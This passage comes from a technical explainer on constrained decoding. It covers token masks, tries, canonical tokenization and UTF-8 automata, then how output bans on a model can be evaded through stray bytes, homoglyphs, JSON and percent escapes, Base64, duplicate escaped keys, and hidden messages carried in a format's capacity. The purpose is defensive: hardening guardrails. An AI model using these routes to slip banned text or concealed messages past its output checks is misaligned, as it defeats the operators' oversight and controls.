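All four ways of writing the name lead to a dash. The mask blocks "f" only after "Za" and "af" only after "Z", so both tokens remain available everywhere else. It would also block a longer token such as "after" immediately following a "Z". Developers can therefore fix the weakness of token bans completely.

Formats based on grammars have a similar problem. Before a parser applies the rules of a grammar, it usually groups characters into units such as numbers, names and brackets. Tokens often span more than one of these units, as Llama's token for two quotation marks and a colon does. *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (2024) works out in advance which units each token completes and which it leaves unfinished. *Weave of Formal Thought* (2026) cites research that identifies the mismatch as a main source of incorrect output. Its system follows several possible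 groupings at once until later characters determine which is right.

### Long lists of permitted values

An allow-list must also accept every way of writing a permitted value in tokens, which is harder when the list is long. An agent may have to choose among thousands of tools, and the American version of the ICD-10 diagnosis catalogue has 74,719 codes. According to *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets*, OpenAI limits such a list to 1,000 values, and Gemini fails at about 120.

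A trie is a tree-shaped automaton that branches wherever two permitted values first differ. The values "medical_billing", "medical_coding" and "medical_records" share one path for "medical_", which then splits into three branches. Because of this sharing, the trie for the diagnosis codes has only 104,709 states for 555,723 characters.

The paper builds the token masks with the Aho–Corasick algorithm, which finds every occurrence of many search terms in one pass over a text. The search terms are the tokens of the vocabulary, and the text is the trie. In the medical example, the algorithm finds that the token "medical" can start a value and that "_bill", "_cod" and "_rec" can follow it. Most of the time goes into preparing the vocabulary, so longer lists of values add little time. With the vocabulary of the open model Qwen3-8B, the program took 30 milliseconds for 10 values and 67 milliseconds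 for 100,000, while XGrammar took 2.7 seconds for the longer list.

In a simpler design, the program runs the tokenizer once on each value and builds the tree from the resulting tokens. The GENRE system used it in 2021 to restrict a model to known names. This design is faster than the character trie for short lists but slower above about 1,000 values, because values that begin with the same letters may not begin with the same tokens. At 10,000 values, it took 369 milliseconds, compared with 52 for the character trie.

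The two designs permit the same strings, so they are equivalent as guardrails. But the token trie accepts only one token sequence for each value, while the character trie also accepts others, such as "med", "ical" and "_billing" for "medical_billing".

### Canonical tokenization

A string's canonical tokenization is the token sequence that the tokenizer produces for it. To test whether a sequence is canonical, a program can join the tokens into text, run the tokenizer on that text and check whether it returns the same tokens.

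Most current models use a tokenizer based on byte-pair encoding. Its developers create the vocabulary by starting from single characters (or bytes) and repeatedly merging the pair of neighbours that occurs most often in a large collection of text. The tokenizer keeps the merges as an ordered list of rules. To cut a new text, it starts again from single characters and always applies the earliest rule on the list that fits. In an example from Cognetta and Okazaki, the rules are t+o, g+y, l+o, p+o and lo+gy, and the tokenizer cuts "topology" like this:

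1. t · o · p · o · l · o · g · y
2. to · p · o · l · o · g · y
3. to · p · o · l · o · gy
4. to · p · o · lo · gy
5. to · po · lo · gy
6. to · po · logy

The result can be surprising. GPT-2's tokenizer cuts "Thing" into "T" and "hing", even though "Th" and "ing" are both in its vocabulary.

Cognetta and Okazaki prove that a finite automaton can recognise canonical sequences. This is not obvious, because an automaton reads from left to right and the merges do not follow that order. They turn the whole list of merge rules into a transducer and compose it with the automaton for a pattern. The combined automaton accepts each permitted string only in its canonical form.

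Another test requires no automata theory. *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz et al., 2025) explains that with byte-pair encoding, it is enough to check each new token against the one before it. The decoder joins the two, runs the tokenizer on the result and allows the new token if the same pair comes back. For example, this test rules out "ing" after "Th".

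Chatzi and colleagues also prove that once a token sequence stops being canonical, no further tokens can make it canonical again. This holds for byte-pair encoding and two other common tokenization methods, so a decoder can enforce canonical output with an ordinary mask at each step.

Real tokenizers complicate this because they first cut the text into chunks, for example at spaces and punctuation, and merge only within a chunk. Vieira and colleagues found that in GPT-2's canonical form, two line breaks at the end of a text are a single token, but if a word follows, the line breaks are two separate tokens. If a model writes the line breaks as two tokens, its output is therefore non-canonical until it adds the next word. Chatzi and colleagues extend their proof to tokenizers with chunks, but under conditions that GPT-2's tokenizer cannot fully meet. Chunking also made Vieira and colleagues'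 pair test wrongly reject some sequences, so they had to add a list of exceptions.

### Does canonical output matter?

Tokenizers encode all of a model's training text in canonical form, but the model still gives non-canonical token sequences some probability. Chatzi and colleagues studied this because providers charge by the token, so two customers can pay different amounts for the same text. In one example, the open model Qwen2.5-7B translated a sentence into the same German text twice, once in 26 tokens and once in 28.

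In one study, researchers asked models to translate, correct or rephrase short Wikipedia texts, running each of 100 prompts 100 times. They also gave the two open models school mathematics problems. In German, between 5% and 29% of the open models' outputs were not canonical.

| Task in German | Llama (8 billion parameters) | Qwen (7 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | 6% | 18% |
| Spell checking | 10% | 19% |
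| Rephrasing | 6% | 5% |
| Mathematics problems | 22% | 29% |

Commercial models also produced non-canonical tokenizations, especially in languages with less training text. In Turkish and Swahili, at least 7% of prompts led an OpenAI model to write the same text with different numbers of tokens. When another OpenAI model had once tokenized a word in a non-canonical way, it repeated that tokenization at every later occurrence in 88% of cases.

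To test whether this does any harm, Chatzi and colleagues returned to the point where each output had left the canonical form and generated ten continuations with a canonical mask and ten without. The mask made little difference. Qwen's accuracy on the mathematics problems was 62% with it and 63% without, and Llama's was 37% either way. Translation scores fell slightly with the mask, from 0.73 to 0.71 for Qwen and from 0.72 to 0.70 for Llama. Chatzi and colleagues attribute the small losses to the mask sometimes forcing the model into an unlikely continuation, a distortion that also affects other masks.

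Vieira and colleagues measured how well six models predict unseen text, in bits per text, where fewer is better. Enforcing canonical output reduced the number of bits for all six, but by about 1% at most. With the version of their method that preserves the relative probabilities of canonical sequences, the reduction in bits equals −log₂ of the share of the unrestricted model's outputs that are canonical. The largest Llama model needed 1.4 fewer bits per text, which implies that only about 38% of its unrestricted outputs are canonical. This share is far lower than in Chatzi and colleagues' tests, probably because the model wrote without a prompt and one non-canonical stretch makes a whole text non-canonical.

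When a model has to choose from a list, it may never use the extra sequences. *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets* gave Qwen3-8B lists of 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 tool names and took 100 samples with each. The model produced the same tokens with the character trie, which allows any token sequence that spells a listed name, as with the token trie, which allows only the canonical one. Without a constraint, 84% to 98% of its answers were on the list.

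In that test, the decoder always picked the most probable token, so the result doesn't show what happens with random sampling. In Tran-Thien's test with presidents' first names, requiring the canonical form did matter, because it stopped the model from starting "Theodore" with the common word "The".

Enforcing canonical output can therefore improve the choice among permitted strings, but it does not change which strings the model can write, so a guardrail over characters does not require it. Other researchers have found that unusual tokenizations of prompts can change how a model responds, including whether it follows its safety training.

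### Characters split across tokens

The examples so far used plain English letters, each of which takes up one byte. A byte has 256 possible values, far too few for all the world's characters, so most characters need several. UTF-8, the encoding that 98.5% of websites use, gives each character between one and four bytes. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Universal Byte-Level Encoding*, list how this works out for different scripts:

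| Characters | Bytes per character |
|---|---|
| English letters, digits, common punctuation | 1 |
| Many Cyrillic, Arabic and Hebrew characters | 2 |
| Most Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Devanagari and Thai characters | 3 |
| Many emoji and some rare Chinese characters | 4 |

Most tokenizers work with bytes because 256 starting symbols are then enough to represent any text. However, a token boundary can fall in the middle of a character. For example, the mathematical symbol ∀ ("for all") consists of three bytes, written in hexadecimal as E2 88 80. A tokenizer might put E2 88 in one token and 80 in the next, in which case neither token is text on its own.

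*UTF-8 Plumbing* (Firestone, Ugare and colleagues, 2025) proves that a vocabulary containing any token that is not valid UTF-8 cannot rule out invalid text, because an output consisting of that token alone would be invalid. This applies to both types of tokenizer the paper surveys. Qwen, Llama 3 and OpenAI's models since GPT-2 have tokens that can begin or end anywhere within a character. Mistral and the first three generations of Gemma use whole characters where possible, but keep a token for each byte to spell rare characters.

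Firestone and colleagues also show that decoding tokens one at a time can give a different text from decoding them together. Decoded alone, each half of ∀ turns into a replacement character, the question mark in a black diamond that browsers show for unreadable text. Several popular programs for serving models, including vLLM, used to garble text this way when they displayed it as the model wrote it. They now wait until a character is complete. A filter that decodes each token separately would have the same fault and could miss a forbidden emoji that the user's screen shows correctly.

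An automaton over characters cannot process part of a character. Firestone and colleagues examined a range of constrained decoding systems and found that two, Synchromesh and SynCode, had problems when a grammar contained emoji or mathematical symbols. They tested SynCode on 100 tweets, asking the model to answer each with exactly one emoji. The version that used automata over characters crashed every time. After they rebuilt it with automata over bytes, it never crashed, and it chose the right emoji for 62% of the tweets.

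### Running the automaton over bytes

To convert a character automaton to bytes, a program replaces each edge with a chain of edges, one for each byte of the character. The edge for ∀ becomes three edges, for E2, 88 and 80, with two new states between them. A token made up of the bytes E2 88 leads to the second new state, where the mask permits tokens that start with 80. Lifting to tokens works as before, with bytes as the alphabet. Several current engines, including XGrammar, use bytes.

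The set of valid UTF-8 texts is itself a regular language. Moon, Oba and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Perplexity*, use a finite automaton for it to measure how often a model writes invalid text. The Unicode standard's table of valid byte sequences translates into eight states:

| State | Meaning | Moves |
|---|---|---|
| u₀ | between characters (start, accepting) | 00–7F to u₀; C2–DF to u₁; E1–EC, EE and EF to u₂; F1–F3 to u₃; E0 to u₄; ED to u₅; F0 to u₆; F4 to u₇ |
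| u₁ | one byte missing | 80–BF to u₀ |
| u₂ | two bytes missing | 80–BF to u₁ |
| u₃ | three bytes missing | 80–BF to u₂ |
| u₄ | just read E0 | A0–BF to u₁ |
| u₅ | just read ED | 80–9F to u₁ |
| u₆ | just read F0 | 90–BF to u₂ |
| u₇ | just read F4 | 80–8F to u₂ |

A model might write the smiling emoji 🙂, whose bytes are F0 9F 99 82, as two tokens of two bytes each. The first byte leads from u₀ to u₆, and the second leads to u₂, where the first token ends with two bytes still missing. Since u₂ is not an accepting state, the mask forbids the end-of-text token. It also forbids every token that starts with an English letter, which lies between 00 and 7F, or with F0, which would begin a new emoji, because u₂ has edges only for 80 to BF. The second token leads through u₁ back to u₀ and completes the character.

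The last four states exclude certain sequences, including overlong encodings, which use more bytes than a character needs. If a decoder accepted them, a letter such as "Z" would have several byte encodings, and a ban on the usual one would miss the others.

A pattern needs the UTF-8 automaton only if it can accept bytes that aren't valid UTF-8. Suppose a rating field permits only 🙂 (F0 9F 99 82) or 🙁 (F0 9F 99 81). The pattern's automaton has a single path for the first three bytes, then one edge for each possible last byte. Both strings are valid, so a second check would add nothing. But a free-text field or a deny-list may accept bytes in any order. The program then has to combine the pattern's automaton with the one for UTF-8, so that the model can write a token only if both have a path for it.

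Without the second automaton, the model can get around the ban on "Zaf" by writing "Za", then the stray byte 80 and then "f". The ban's automaton returns to its first state on the stray byte and so allows the "f". A chat program that silently drops invalid bytes would then show the customer "Zaf". The Unicode standard, which Firestone and colleagues quote, strongly discourages dropping bytes this way because joining the text on either side can give it a new meaning. With both automata, the model cannot write the stray byte, since u₀ has no edge for 80. The combination needs only ten states in which the output is still allowed: eight for when no part of the name has just appeared, and one each for after "Z" and after "Za".

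How much the mask has to correct depends on the model. Moon and colleagues trained a small, 355-million-parameter model on English, Japanese, Korean and Chinese. Its general ability to predict text levelled off after 2.1 billion tokens of training, and its ability to write valid UTF-8 levelled off after 4.2 billion. When given only the first two bytes of a character, the trained model had a validity score of 95% to 96% for characters in the training text and 87% for four-byte characters absent from it. These scores give partial credit for unfinished characters, and the share of fully valid outputs was substantially lower.

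A mask would raise validity to 100%, but the model might still write the wrong character. When Moon and colleagues put the beginning of a character into a suitable sentence, the model completed the character correctly about 60% of the time.

### Special tokens and implementation errors

Vocabularies also include special tokens that do not stand for any text. Some mark the end of an output or the beginning of a user's turn, and others pad short inputs to a common length. *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets* leaves all of them out of its index except the end-of-text token.

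Software has to exclude special tokens explicitly, because each one has a written name in the vocabulary file that a program can mistake for ordinary text. A pattern with a free-text field would then accept the name like any other word, and the model could write a turn marker in the middle of a customer reply. Programs usually remove special tokens before displaying text, so a ban could fail in the same way as with the stray byte, because the automaton would process text between "Za" and "f" that the customer never sees. If the software instead treated special tokens as empty text, the automaton could read them in any state without leaving it, and the model could go on writing padding until it reached the token limit.

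*Pitfalls, Subtleties, and Techniques in Automata-Based Subword-Level Constrained Generation* reports many subtle problems in building such a system for Llama 2. Some of them also occur in existing libraries, and they can make a model's answers worse. For example, Llama 2's vocabulary has one token for "sample" with the preceding space and another without it. If a library ignores the difference, its automaton is one character behind the real text, so it may block a correct answer or accept one with a space where the pattern has none.

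These faults are not inherent in constrained decoding. A library can fix them by running its automata over the exact bytes the reader will receive and masking every special token that does not belong in the output. To catch errors in the library itself, a developer can match the finished text against the original pattern again, in the form the next program or person will receive. This check comes too late for a chat reply that appears word by word, because the reader has already seen the text.

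## Text outside the automaton's alphabet, and text decoded after the check

Even if a library runs its automata over exactly the right bytes, a model may be able to get a forbidden message past them. It can use a character that the pattern's author did not think of, or a code that another program later turns into ordinary text. Whether this works depends on the kind of list and on what happens to the output afterwards:

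- Under an allow-list, a character that the pattern does not mention has no edge in the automaton, so the model cannot write it.
- Under a deny-list, every character that the pattern does not mention counts as "anything else", and the model can write it freely.
- Under either kind of list, the model can write permitted text that a later program decodes into something the automaton never read.

Suppose the company bans the name of a second competitor, ACME, in the `"reply"` field of the assistant's JSON records. The table compares this ban, applied to the text as the model writes it, with the rule for the queue field, which permits only three queue names.

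| Text | How a customer could get "ACME" from it | Possible in the queue field? | Possible despite the ban? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACME | it is the name | no | no |
| ΑCME | the first letter is a Greek capital alpha, which looks like a Latin A | no | yes |
| АКМЕ | it is the name in Cyrillic letters | no | yes |
| \u0041CME | a JSON parser turns the first six characters into an A | no | yes |

### Unlisted characters under an allow-list

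UTF-8 stores the Greek alpha as the bytes CE and 91. Neither byte appears on any edge of the queue field's automaton, so the token index has no entries for tokens that contain an alpha, and the mask sets the probability of those tokens to zero. Some libraries give every automaton an alphabet of all 256 bytes and send the unlisted bytes to a dead state, which has the same effect.

An allow-list also blocks characters that did not exist when the developer wrote it, while a deny-list lets them through. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, grows over time, and the Unicode Consortium's *The Unicode® Standard* (2026) is the 18th major version.

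### Wildcards and negated classes

The protection works only where the pattern lists the characters it allows. In a regular expression, a full stop matches any character, usually except a line break, and a negated class such as `[^0-9]` matches any character except the ones named. Either can appear in the middle of an otherwise strict format, which then acts as a deny-list at that position.

For example, the company might add a field for notes with the pattern `[^0-9]+`, to keep customers' phone numbers out of its records. The pattern excludes only the ten characters 0 to 9, so the model can still write a phone number in words, in the Arabic digits ٠ to ٩, in the wide digits of Japanese typesetting, or with circled numbers such as ④.

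In an automaton that bans a name, almost every character follows an "anything else" edge. UTF-8 can encode 1,112,064 characters. In the start state of the automaton that bans ACME, the letter A leads to a new state and the other 1,112,063 characters lead back to the start. Developers often get "anything else" edges from ready-made patterns instead of writing them. Koo and colleagues, for instance, provide patterns for a paragraph, a quoted string and all text up to a stop phrase.

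### Look-alike letters and normalisation

A person would mistake ACME spelled with a Greek alpha for the real name, but a database lookup would not match it, because the lookup compares character codes. Look-alikes are therefore mainly a problem where people read the output, as in the reply field.

Unicode has two tools that could help. The first is normalisation, which converts different ways of writing the same text into one. *Unicode Normalization Forms* (Whistler, 2025) defines four versions. NFC and NFD merge only spellings that should always look the same, such as "Ç" as a single character and "C" followed by a separate cedilla. NFKC and NFKD also merge characters that differ in style, including wide and narrow letters, font variants, circled digits and superscripts, and they turn Roman numerals into ordinary letters. For example, a model could write the C and M in ACME with Unicode's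 separate Roman numeral characters, and NFKC would change them into ordinary letters.

NFKC would not change the Greek alpha, because it is a different letter rather than a variant of A. NFKC can also damage text unrelated to the ban, for example by turning 2⁵ into 25. Whistler warns against applying it blindly to arbitrary text.

The second tool is a table of confusable characters. Davis and Suignard (2025), in *Unicode Security Mechanisms*, use it to compute a "skeleton" for any string. For text that runs from left to right, this takes four steps:

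1. Convert the string to NFD, which separates letters from their accents.
2. Delete characters that are normally invisible, such as the zero-width joiner.
3. Replace each character with the prototype that the table lists for it. The Greek alpha becomes a Latin A, and "œ" becomes "oe".
4. Convert the result to NFD again.

Two strings are confusable if they have the same skeleton. "ΑCME" and "ACME" do, so a ban on any string with the skeleton of "ACME" would catch the spelling with a Greek alpha. It would also catch "АСМЕ" written entirely in Cyrillic letters that look like Latin ones. A simpler test that only checks for mixed alphabets would miss this spelling, as it misses the Cyrillic version of "scope" in Davis and Suignard's example.

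But the skeleton of the transliteration "АКМЕ" is "AKME", which is not on the list. "ÁCME" gets through too, because the skeleton keeps the accent. According to paultendo's blog post *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, the table covers about 6,565 characters and is meant for detecting look-alikes, not for rewriting text. The table and NFKC sometimes conflict. NFKC turns the long s of old printing (ſ) into an s, while the table treats it as a look-alike of f, so the result depends on which one a program applies first.

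The table also causes false alarms. Davis and Suignard expect tests based on it to flag many legitimate words in Latin or Cyrillic script, such as "circle", which has a Cyrillic lookalike. A string of existing characters has the same normalised form in every current and future version of Unicode, but its skeleton may change, and the Unicode Consortium (2026) announced significant revisions to the confusables data for version 18.0. A company that relies on skeletons has to rebuild its bans after each update.

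### JSON escapes and checks in the wrong order

The last row of the first table needs no unusual characters. JSON ends a string with a quotation mark, so a quotation mark inside the string needs a backslash before it, as in `\"`. *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format* (Bray, 2017), the current standard, also lets a writer replace any of the first 65,536 characters in Unicode with `\u` and the character's number in four hexadecimal digits. Later characters, including most emoji, take two such codes in a row.

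A JSON parser reads `\u0041CME` as ACME because 0041 is the code for A. The codes for C, M and E are 0043, 004D and 0045. The standard permits hexadecimal digits in upper or lower case, so M can be escaped as `\u004D` or `\u004d`. Counting the plain letter, A, C and E can each be written in two ways and M in three, so ACME has 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 24 spellings in JSON, and a ban on the raw text blocks only one of them.

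Programmers have long known this type of mistake. MITRE's *CWE-180*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes programs that validate an input before converting it to its standard form. In one case, a product checked a web address for characters such as "<" before decoding it, so codes such as %3E got through.

Allow-lists can fail in the same way. The entry also gives the example of a program that opens a file only if its path starts with `/safe_dir/`. The path `/safe_dir/../` passes this test, but the two dots mean "one folder up", so the program ends up outside the safe folder.

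Something similar could happen to the queue field. Suppose the schema permits extra fields with any content, and the engine only checks that their names, as written, differ from "queue" and "ticket". The model could then write this record:

`{"queue":"billing","ticket":4071,"\u0071ueue":"holidays"}`

The code `\u0071` stands for "q", so after decoding, the record has two fields called "queue". Bray writes that software's behaviour is unpredictable when it receives duplicate names, and that many parsers report only the last one. The ticketing program might therefore receive "holidays", which is not on the list. A schema that forbids extra fields prevents this.

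MITRE recommends decoding input before validating it, and making sure that no program decodes the same input twice. A filter that checks finished replies can do this directly, but a token mask can't because it is applied while the text is still incomplete and encoded. Masking therefore requires either a format with only one spelling for each character or an automaton that accounts for the decoder.

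### How engines apply string patterns

JSON Schema lets developers attach a regular expression to a string field. The pattern describes the decoded value, so an engine has to translate it into a pattern for the encoded text that the model writes. The schema is usually a JSON file, so a parser has to decode the pattern too. The phone number example in JSON Schema's *regular expressions* uses `\\(` for a literal opening parenthesis, and a parser turns this into `\(` before the engine reads it.

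Only some engines make the translation. The source code of *llguidance 1.5.0* passes patterns for field names, and strings with no pattern, through a function that rewrites them for JSON. The function comes from the library *derivre 0.3.9*, whose documentation gives the example of `[A-Z\n]+`, a pattern that matches capital letters and line breaks. The function turns it into `([A-Z]|\\n)+`, so the model can write a line break only as a backslash and an "n", and the letters only as themselves. This solves the problem with ACME by ruling out 23 of its 24 spellings.

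llama.cpp has placed patterns between quotation marks without translating them. This is visible in a correction from October 2024, llama.cpp's *grammar : fix JSON Schema for string regex with top-level alt*. For the pattern `A|B|C|D`, the program had produced a rule in which only A came with an opening quotation mark and only D with a closing one, so the output was never valid JSON. The correction added parentheses around the pattern but still applied it to the raw text. With this approach, `[A-Z\n]+` would let the model write an actual line break inside a string, which JSON does not allow. A ban on ACME would miss the escaped spellings.

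The details can also vary within one library. In their speed tests, Koo and colleagues used a pattern for quoted strings that permits a backslash only before a quotation mark, another backslash or the letter "n", so the model cannot write `\u0041`. The code of *llguidance 1.5.0* contains a looser definition of a string character, which accepts `\u` followed by any four hexadecimal digits. A developer who relies on a ban should test it with escaped text in each kind of field.

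### One automaton for every encoded spelling

If an engine has to permit escapes, the developer does not need to list every spelling of a banned name, because for a large class of decoders a single automaton can recognise them all. A list would be manageable for ACME, which has 24 spellings, but a ten-letter name has at least 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

The condition is that the decoder must be a finite-state transducer, like the detokenizer. Let D be such a decoder and let B be a deterministic automaton that accepts every text containing ACME. Then the set of all texts that D turns into a text containing ACME is a regular language. The proof constructs an automaton for it:

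1. Each state of the new automaton is a pair (d, b), where d is a state of the decoder and b is a state of B. It starts in the pair of start states.
2. When the new automaton reads a symbol, the decoder moves from d to its next state d′ and writes some text w, which may be empty.
3. B reads w and moves from b to b′. The new automaton moves to (d′, b′).
4. The new automaton accepts if the decoder can stop in d and B accepts in b.

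After any input x, the pair consists of the decoder's state after reading x and B's state after reading the decoded text D(x). This is true at the start, when both texts are empty, and each step preserves it. The new automaton therefore accepts x exactly when D(x) contains ACME. If the decoder has m states and B has n, there are at most m × n pairs, so the new automaton is finite.

To enforce the ban, the developer makes the automaton accept only in states where the decoder can stop and B does not accept. The automaton has no edges for malformed codes, so the model cannot write them.

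The same composition turned a character automaton into a token automaton. Koo and colleagues proved the result for the special case in which the decoder is the detokenizer. Since one transducer's output can feed another, a library can connect the detokenizer to the JSON decoder, and the JSON decoder to the automaton that enforces the ban. The mask then blocks a token if its text would decode to the forbidden name.

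If a reader might either decode a text or take it literally, the transducer must include both options, which makes it nondeterministic. The ban should then cover every text with at least one forbidden reading. This set is still regular, but the developer has to apply Rabin and Scott's construction, which can make the automaton much larger, before swapping accepting and non-accepting states.

### The ban for JSON escapes, built out

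A complete decoder for `\u` codes has to store up to three hexadecimal digits until it reads the fourth. This takes 4,371 states, of which 16 + 256 + 4,096 are for the digits and three are for ordinary text, a backslash and `\u`. The ban on ACME needs far fewer because the codes for its four letters all begin with 004. Once a code differs from 004, the automaton only has to count the remaining digits.

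Let k be the number of letters of the name, from 0 to 3, that the decoded text currently ends in. The plain ban changes k like this: an A always makes it 1, a C changes 1 to 2, an M changes 2 to 3, and the mask blocks an E when k is 3. Everything else resets k to 0. With escapes, the automaton has these states:

| State | Text just read | Moves |
|---|---|---|
| text, k | a complete character | backslash to "backslash, k"; any other character as in the plain ban |
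| backslash, k | `\` | u to "u, k"; the end of a short escape such as `\n` to "text, 0" |
| u, k | `\u` | 0 to "0, k"; another digit to "skip 3" |
| 0, k | `\u0` | 0 to "00, k"; another digit to "skip 2" |
| 00, k | `\u00` | 4 to "004, k"; another digit to "skip 1" |
| 004, k | `\u004` | 1, 3, 5 and D or d as if the plain ban had read A, C, E and M; another digit to "text, 0" |
| skip 3, 2 or 1 | a code for some other character | any digit to the next lower number, and from "skip 1" to "text, 0" |

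Each of the first six rows stands for four states, one for each value of k, and the last row stands for three. The automaton therefore has 27 states in which the output is still allowed, compared with four for the plain ban.

If the model writes `\u0041CM`, the first code moves the automaton to "text, 1", and the next two letters move it to "text, 3". The mask then blocks the letter E. The model can still write `\u004`, which could become an F (`\u0046`), but the mask then blocks the digit 5, which would complete the E. Some other digit is always allowed, so the model can always continue.

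The restriction's reliability depends on how accurately the table describes the decoder. The table treats every code for another character as a real character that interrupts the name. But characters with high numbers take two codes, and half of such a pair, for example `\uDEAD`, represents no character on its own. Bray notes that the JSON grammar nevertheless allows it and that programs handle it unpredictably. If a program dropped the code, `AC\uDEADME` would become ACME. A careful developer would therefore add states that allow these codes only in complete pairs.

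### Percent codes, letter case and Base64

Web addresses use percent-encoding, which writes a byte as a percent sign and two hexadecimal digits. A can be written as %41, and M as %4D or %4d, so ACME again has 24 spellings. The codes are shorter than in JSON, and 13 states are enough: three for each value of k (ordinary text, "%" and "%4") and one for skipping the last digit of other codes.

Case folding converts capital and small letters to the same form, so that "Acme" and "acme" count as the same name. The transducer that does this needs one state, because it converts each letter without regard to its neighbours. ACME can be written in 2⁴ = 16 combinations of capital and small letters, but the ban needs only four states, with an edge for each form of each letter. The ban also blocks the ordinary word "acme", meaning a high point. A ban on look-alikes works the same way, with an edge for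 every character that the confusables table assigns to the same letter.

Combining JSON escapes with case folding raises the number of spellings to 384. The codes for the lowercase letters are 0061, 0063, 006D and 0065, which end in the same digits as the codes for the capitals. The automaton can therefore treat `\u006` like `\u004` and still needs only 27 states.

Base64 looks more difficult because it replaces the letters of the name. It represents any data, such as an email attachment, with 64 common characters. The encoder takes three bytes at a time, divides their 24 bits into four groups of six and writes one character for each group. The characters that encode a name therefore depend on where the name starts within a three-byte group.

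| Text | Bytes before the name | In Base64 | Part that comes from the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACME | 0 | QUNNRQ== | QUNNR, then one of 16 characters (here Q) |
| (ACME) | 1 | KEFDTUUp | one of 4 characters (here E), FDTU, then one of 4 (here U) |
| : ACME | 2 | OiBBQ01F | one of 16 characters (here B), then BQ01F |

The variable characters share some of their bits with the text before or after the name. Each of the three positions has 16 possible forms, for a total of 48, and longer texts only repeat these positions.

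A Base64 decoder is still a finite-state transducer. It only has to store the bits it has read but not yet written as part of a full byte. There are six such bits after the first character of a group (64 possibilities), four after the second (16 possibilities), two after the third (4 possibilities), and none after the fourth (1 possibility). The decoder therefore has 85 states, ignoring the equals signs that fill up the last group. Combining it with the four-state automaton for the ban gives an automaton with at most 4 × 85 = 340 states.

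### Where the construction stops

Each additional decoder can multiply the number of states. If someone encodes a text in Base64 twice, the ban may need up to 85 × 85 × 4 = 28,900 states, and with three layers almost 2.5 million. By Asadulaev's figures for a vocabulary of 248,000 tokens, a full token table for 28,900 states would take about 22 gigabytes. Many of the states may be equivalent, as with the JSON escapes, and an engine can compute masks as it goes instead of storing a table. But some decoders have too many states to be practical, even though the number is finite. The usual compression method for ZIP files can copy any passage from the previous 32,768 bytes, so its state includes all of those bytes.

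Repeated decoding also increases the number of spellings. In percent-encoding, %25 stands for the percent sign, so %2541 becomes %41 after one round of decoding and A after two. If the decoder rejects malformed codes, ACME has 24 spellings for one round and 2,376 for two. A ban that covers only the spellings for one round misses most of the 2,376, which is another reason for MITRE's advice against decoding twice.

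Any fixed number of rounds still gives a finite-state transducer, but repeating a step until nothing changes may not. For example, a clean-up program might delete every pair of empty brackets, `()`, and start again until none are left. It would turn `A((()))CME` into ACME, but would leave a bracket behind in `A((())CME`. To tell such texts apart, an automaton would have to match brackets nested to any depth, which no finite automaton can do. A decoder can also violate the condition without causing trouble. A one-way transducer with finitely many states cannot reverse a text of arbitrary length, but the company only has to ban "EMCA" to stop a customer who reads backwards.

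All of this assumes that the company knows which decoder the reader will use. A customer can make up a code and explain it in the prompt, for example by asking the assistant to replace every letter with the next one in the alphabet. ACME then becomes BDNF. The company could ban BDNF too, but that is also the usual abbreviation for a protein in the brain, so the assistant could no longer discuss the protein.

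Banning every possible code won't work because it would also ban ordinary words. If the customer can replace each letter of the alphabet with any other, every sequence of four different letters is ACME in some code. That covers 358,800 sequences, or 79% of all four-letter combinations, including "tick", the start of "ticket". In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) therefore separate fixed lists of banned phrasings, which a program can enforce exactly, from the question of what a recipient can decode.

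### Choosing a safer format

The simplest protection is to permit only a small set of characters. Davis and Suignard call such restrictions an important security technique for identifiers, such as user names and web addresses, and note that the excluded characters can remain available in ordinary text. For a short comment in English, the company could use the pattern `[A-Za-z0-9 .,?'-]{1,200}`. It excludes the backslash and the percent sign, so the model cannot write JSON escapes or percent codes. It permits only characters from ASCII, the basic set of English letters, digits and symbols, so it also excludes Greek and Cyrillic look-alikes, and normalisation leaves the text unchanged. The model could still write "ACM3", "A C M E" or the name in Base64 without the equals signs. The amount of hidden text that could fit into such a field depends on how many strings the pattern permits.

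A small set of characters is harder to choose for other languages. The company would have to add "ü" for a customer named Müller. In Persian, it could not exclude all invisible characters. Davis and Suignard give the example of a word that means "names" but changes to "a letter" when a zero-width character separates two of its letters. The company could keep a separate list for each language it supports, which at least prevents a reply from mixing alphabets.

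Whatever the language, the pattern should list the characters it permits and avoid wildcards and negated classes. If a field must accept free text, the engine should allow only one spelling of each character, as in derivre's example. If the engine cannot do this, the developer can build the known decoders into the ban.

For free text, the company can also check the finished reply before sending it. The program should decode the reply exactly once, normalise it, look for the name, and then send the version it has checked. If it sends the original instead, a later program may decode it differently. MITRE's corrected version of the file example also converts the path first, tests the result and returns that result.

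When a chat reply appears piece by piece, the program also has to handle text that spans two pieces. Whistler points out that joining two normalised strings can produce a string that is not normalised, for instance if the first ends in "a" and the second begins with a separate circumflex. The program should therefore hold back the last few characters of each piece until the next one arrives. It needs to do this to enforce the ban anyway, since one piece may end in "AC" and the next begin with "ME".

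## How much information a permitted format can carry

The comment field `[A-Za-z0-9 .,?'-]{1,200}` excludes escapes and look-alikes, but a model could still hide a message in it by choosing among the strings that the pattern allows. How much it can hide depends on the format's capacity, the base-2 logarithm of the number of permitted strings. A format with two permitted strings has a capacity of 1 bit, and each doubling of the number of strings adds another bit.

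In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), Claude Shannon preferred to measure information with logarithms because they add when the numbers of possibilities multiply. In the support assistant's records, the choice among 3 queue names can carry up to 1.6 bits and the choice among 9,000 ticket numbers up to 13.1 bits, so the whole record can carry up to 14.7 bits.

### Counting strings with a matrix

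Multiplying the number of possible values for each field gives the number of possible ticket records, because the two fields are independent. If the permitted symbols depend on earlier symbols, a program can use the automaton to count the permitted strings.

Suppose the company's assistant also plans when to water the office plants. It writes one digit per day, 1 for watering and 0 for no watering, and it must never water on two days in a row. The permitted schedules are the binary strings without two adjacent 1s. An automaton for them needs two states, both accepting:

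| State | On 0 | On 1 |
|---|---|---|
| dry (start, or no watering the day before) | stay in dry | go to wet |
| wet (watering the day before) | go to dry | no edge |

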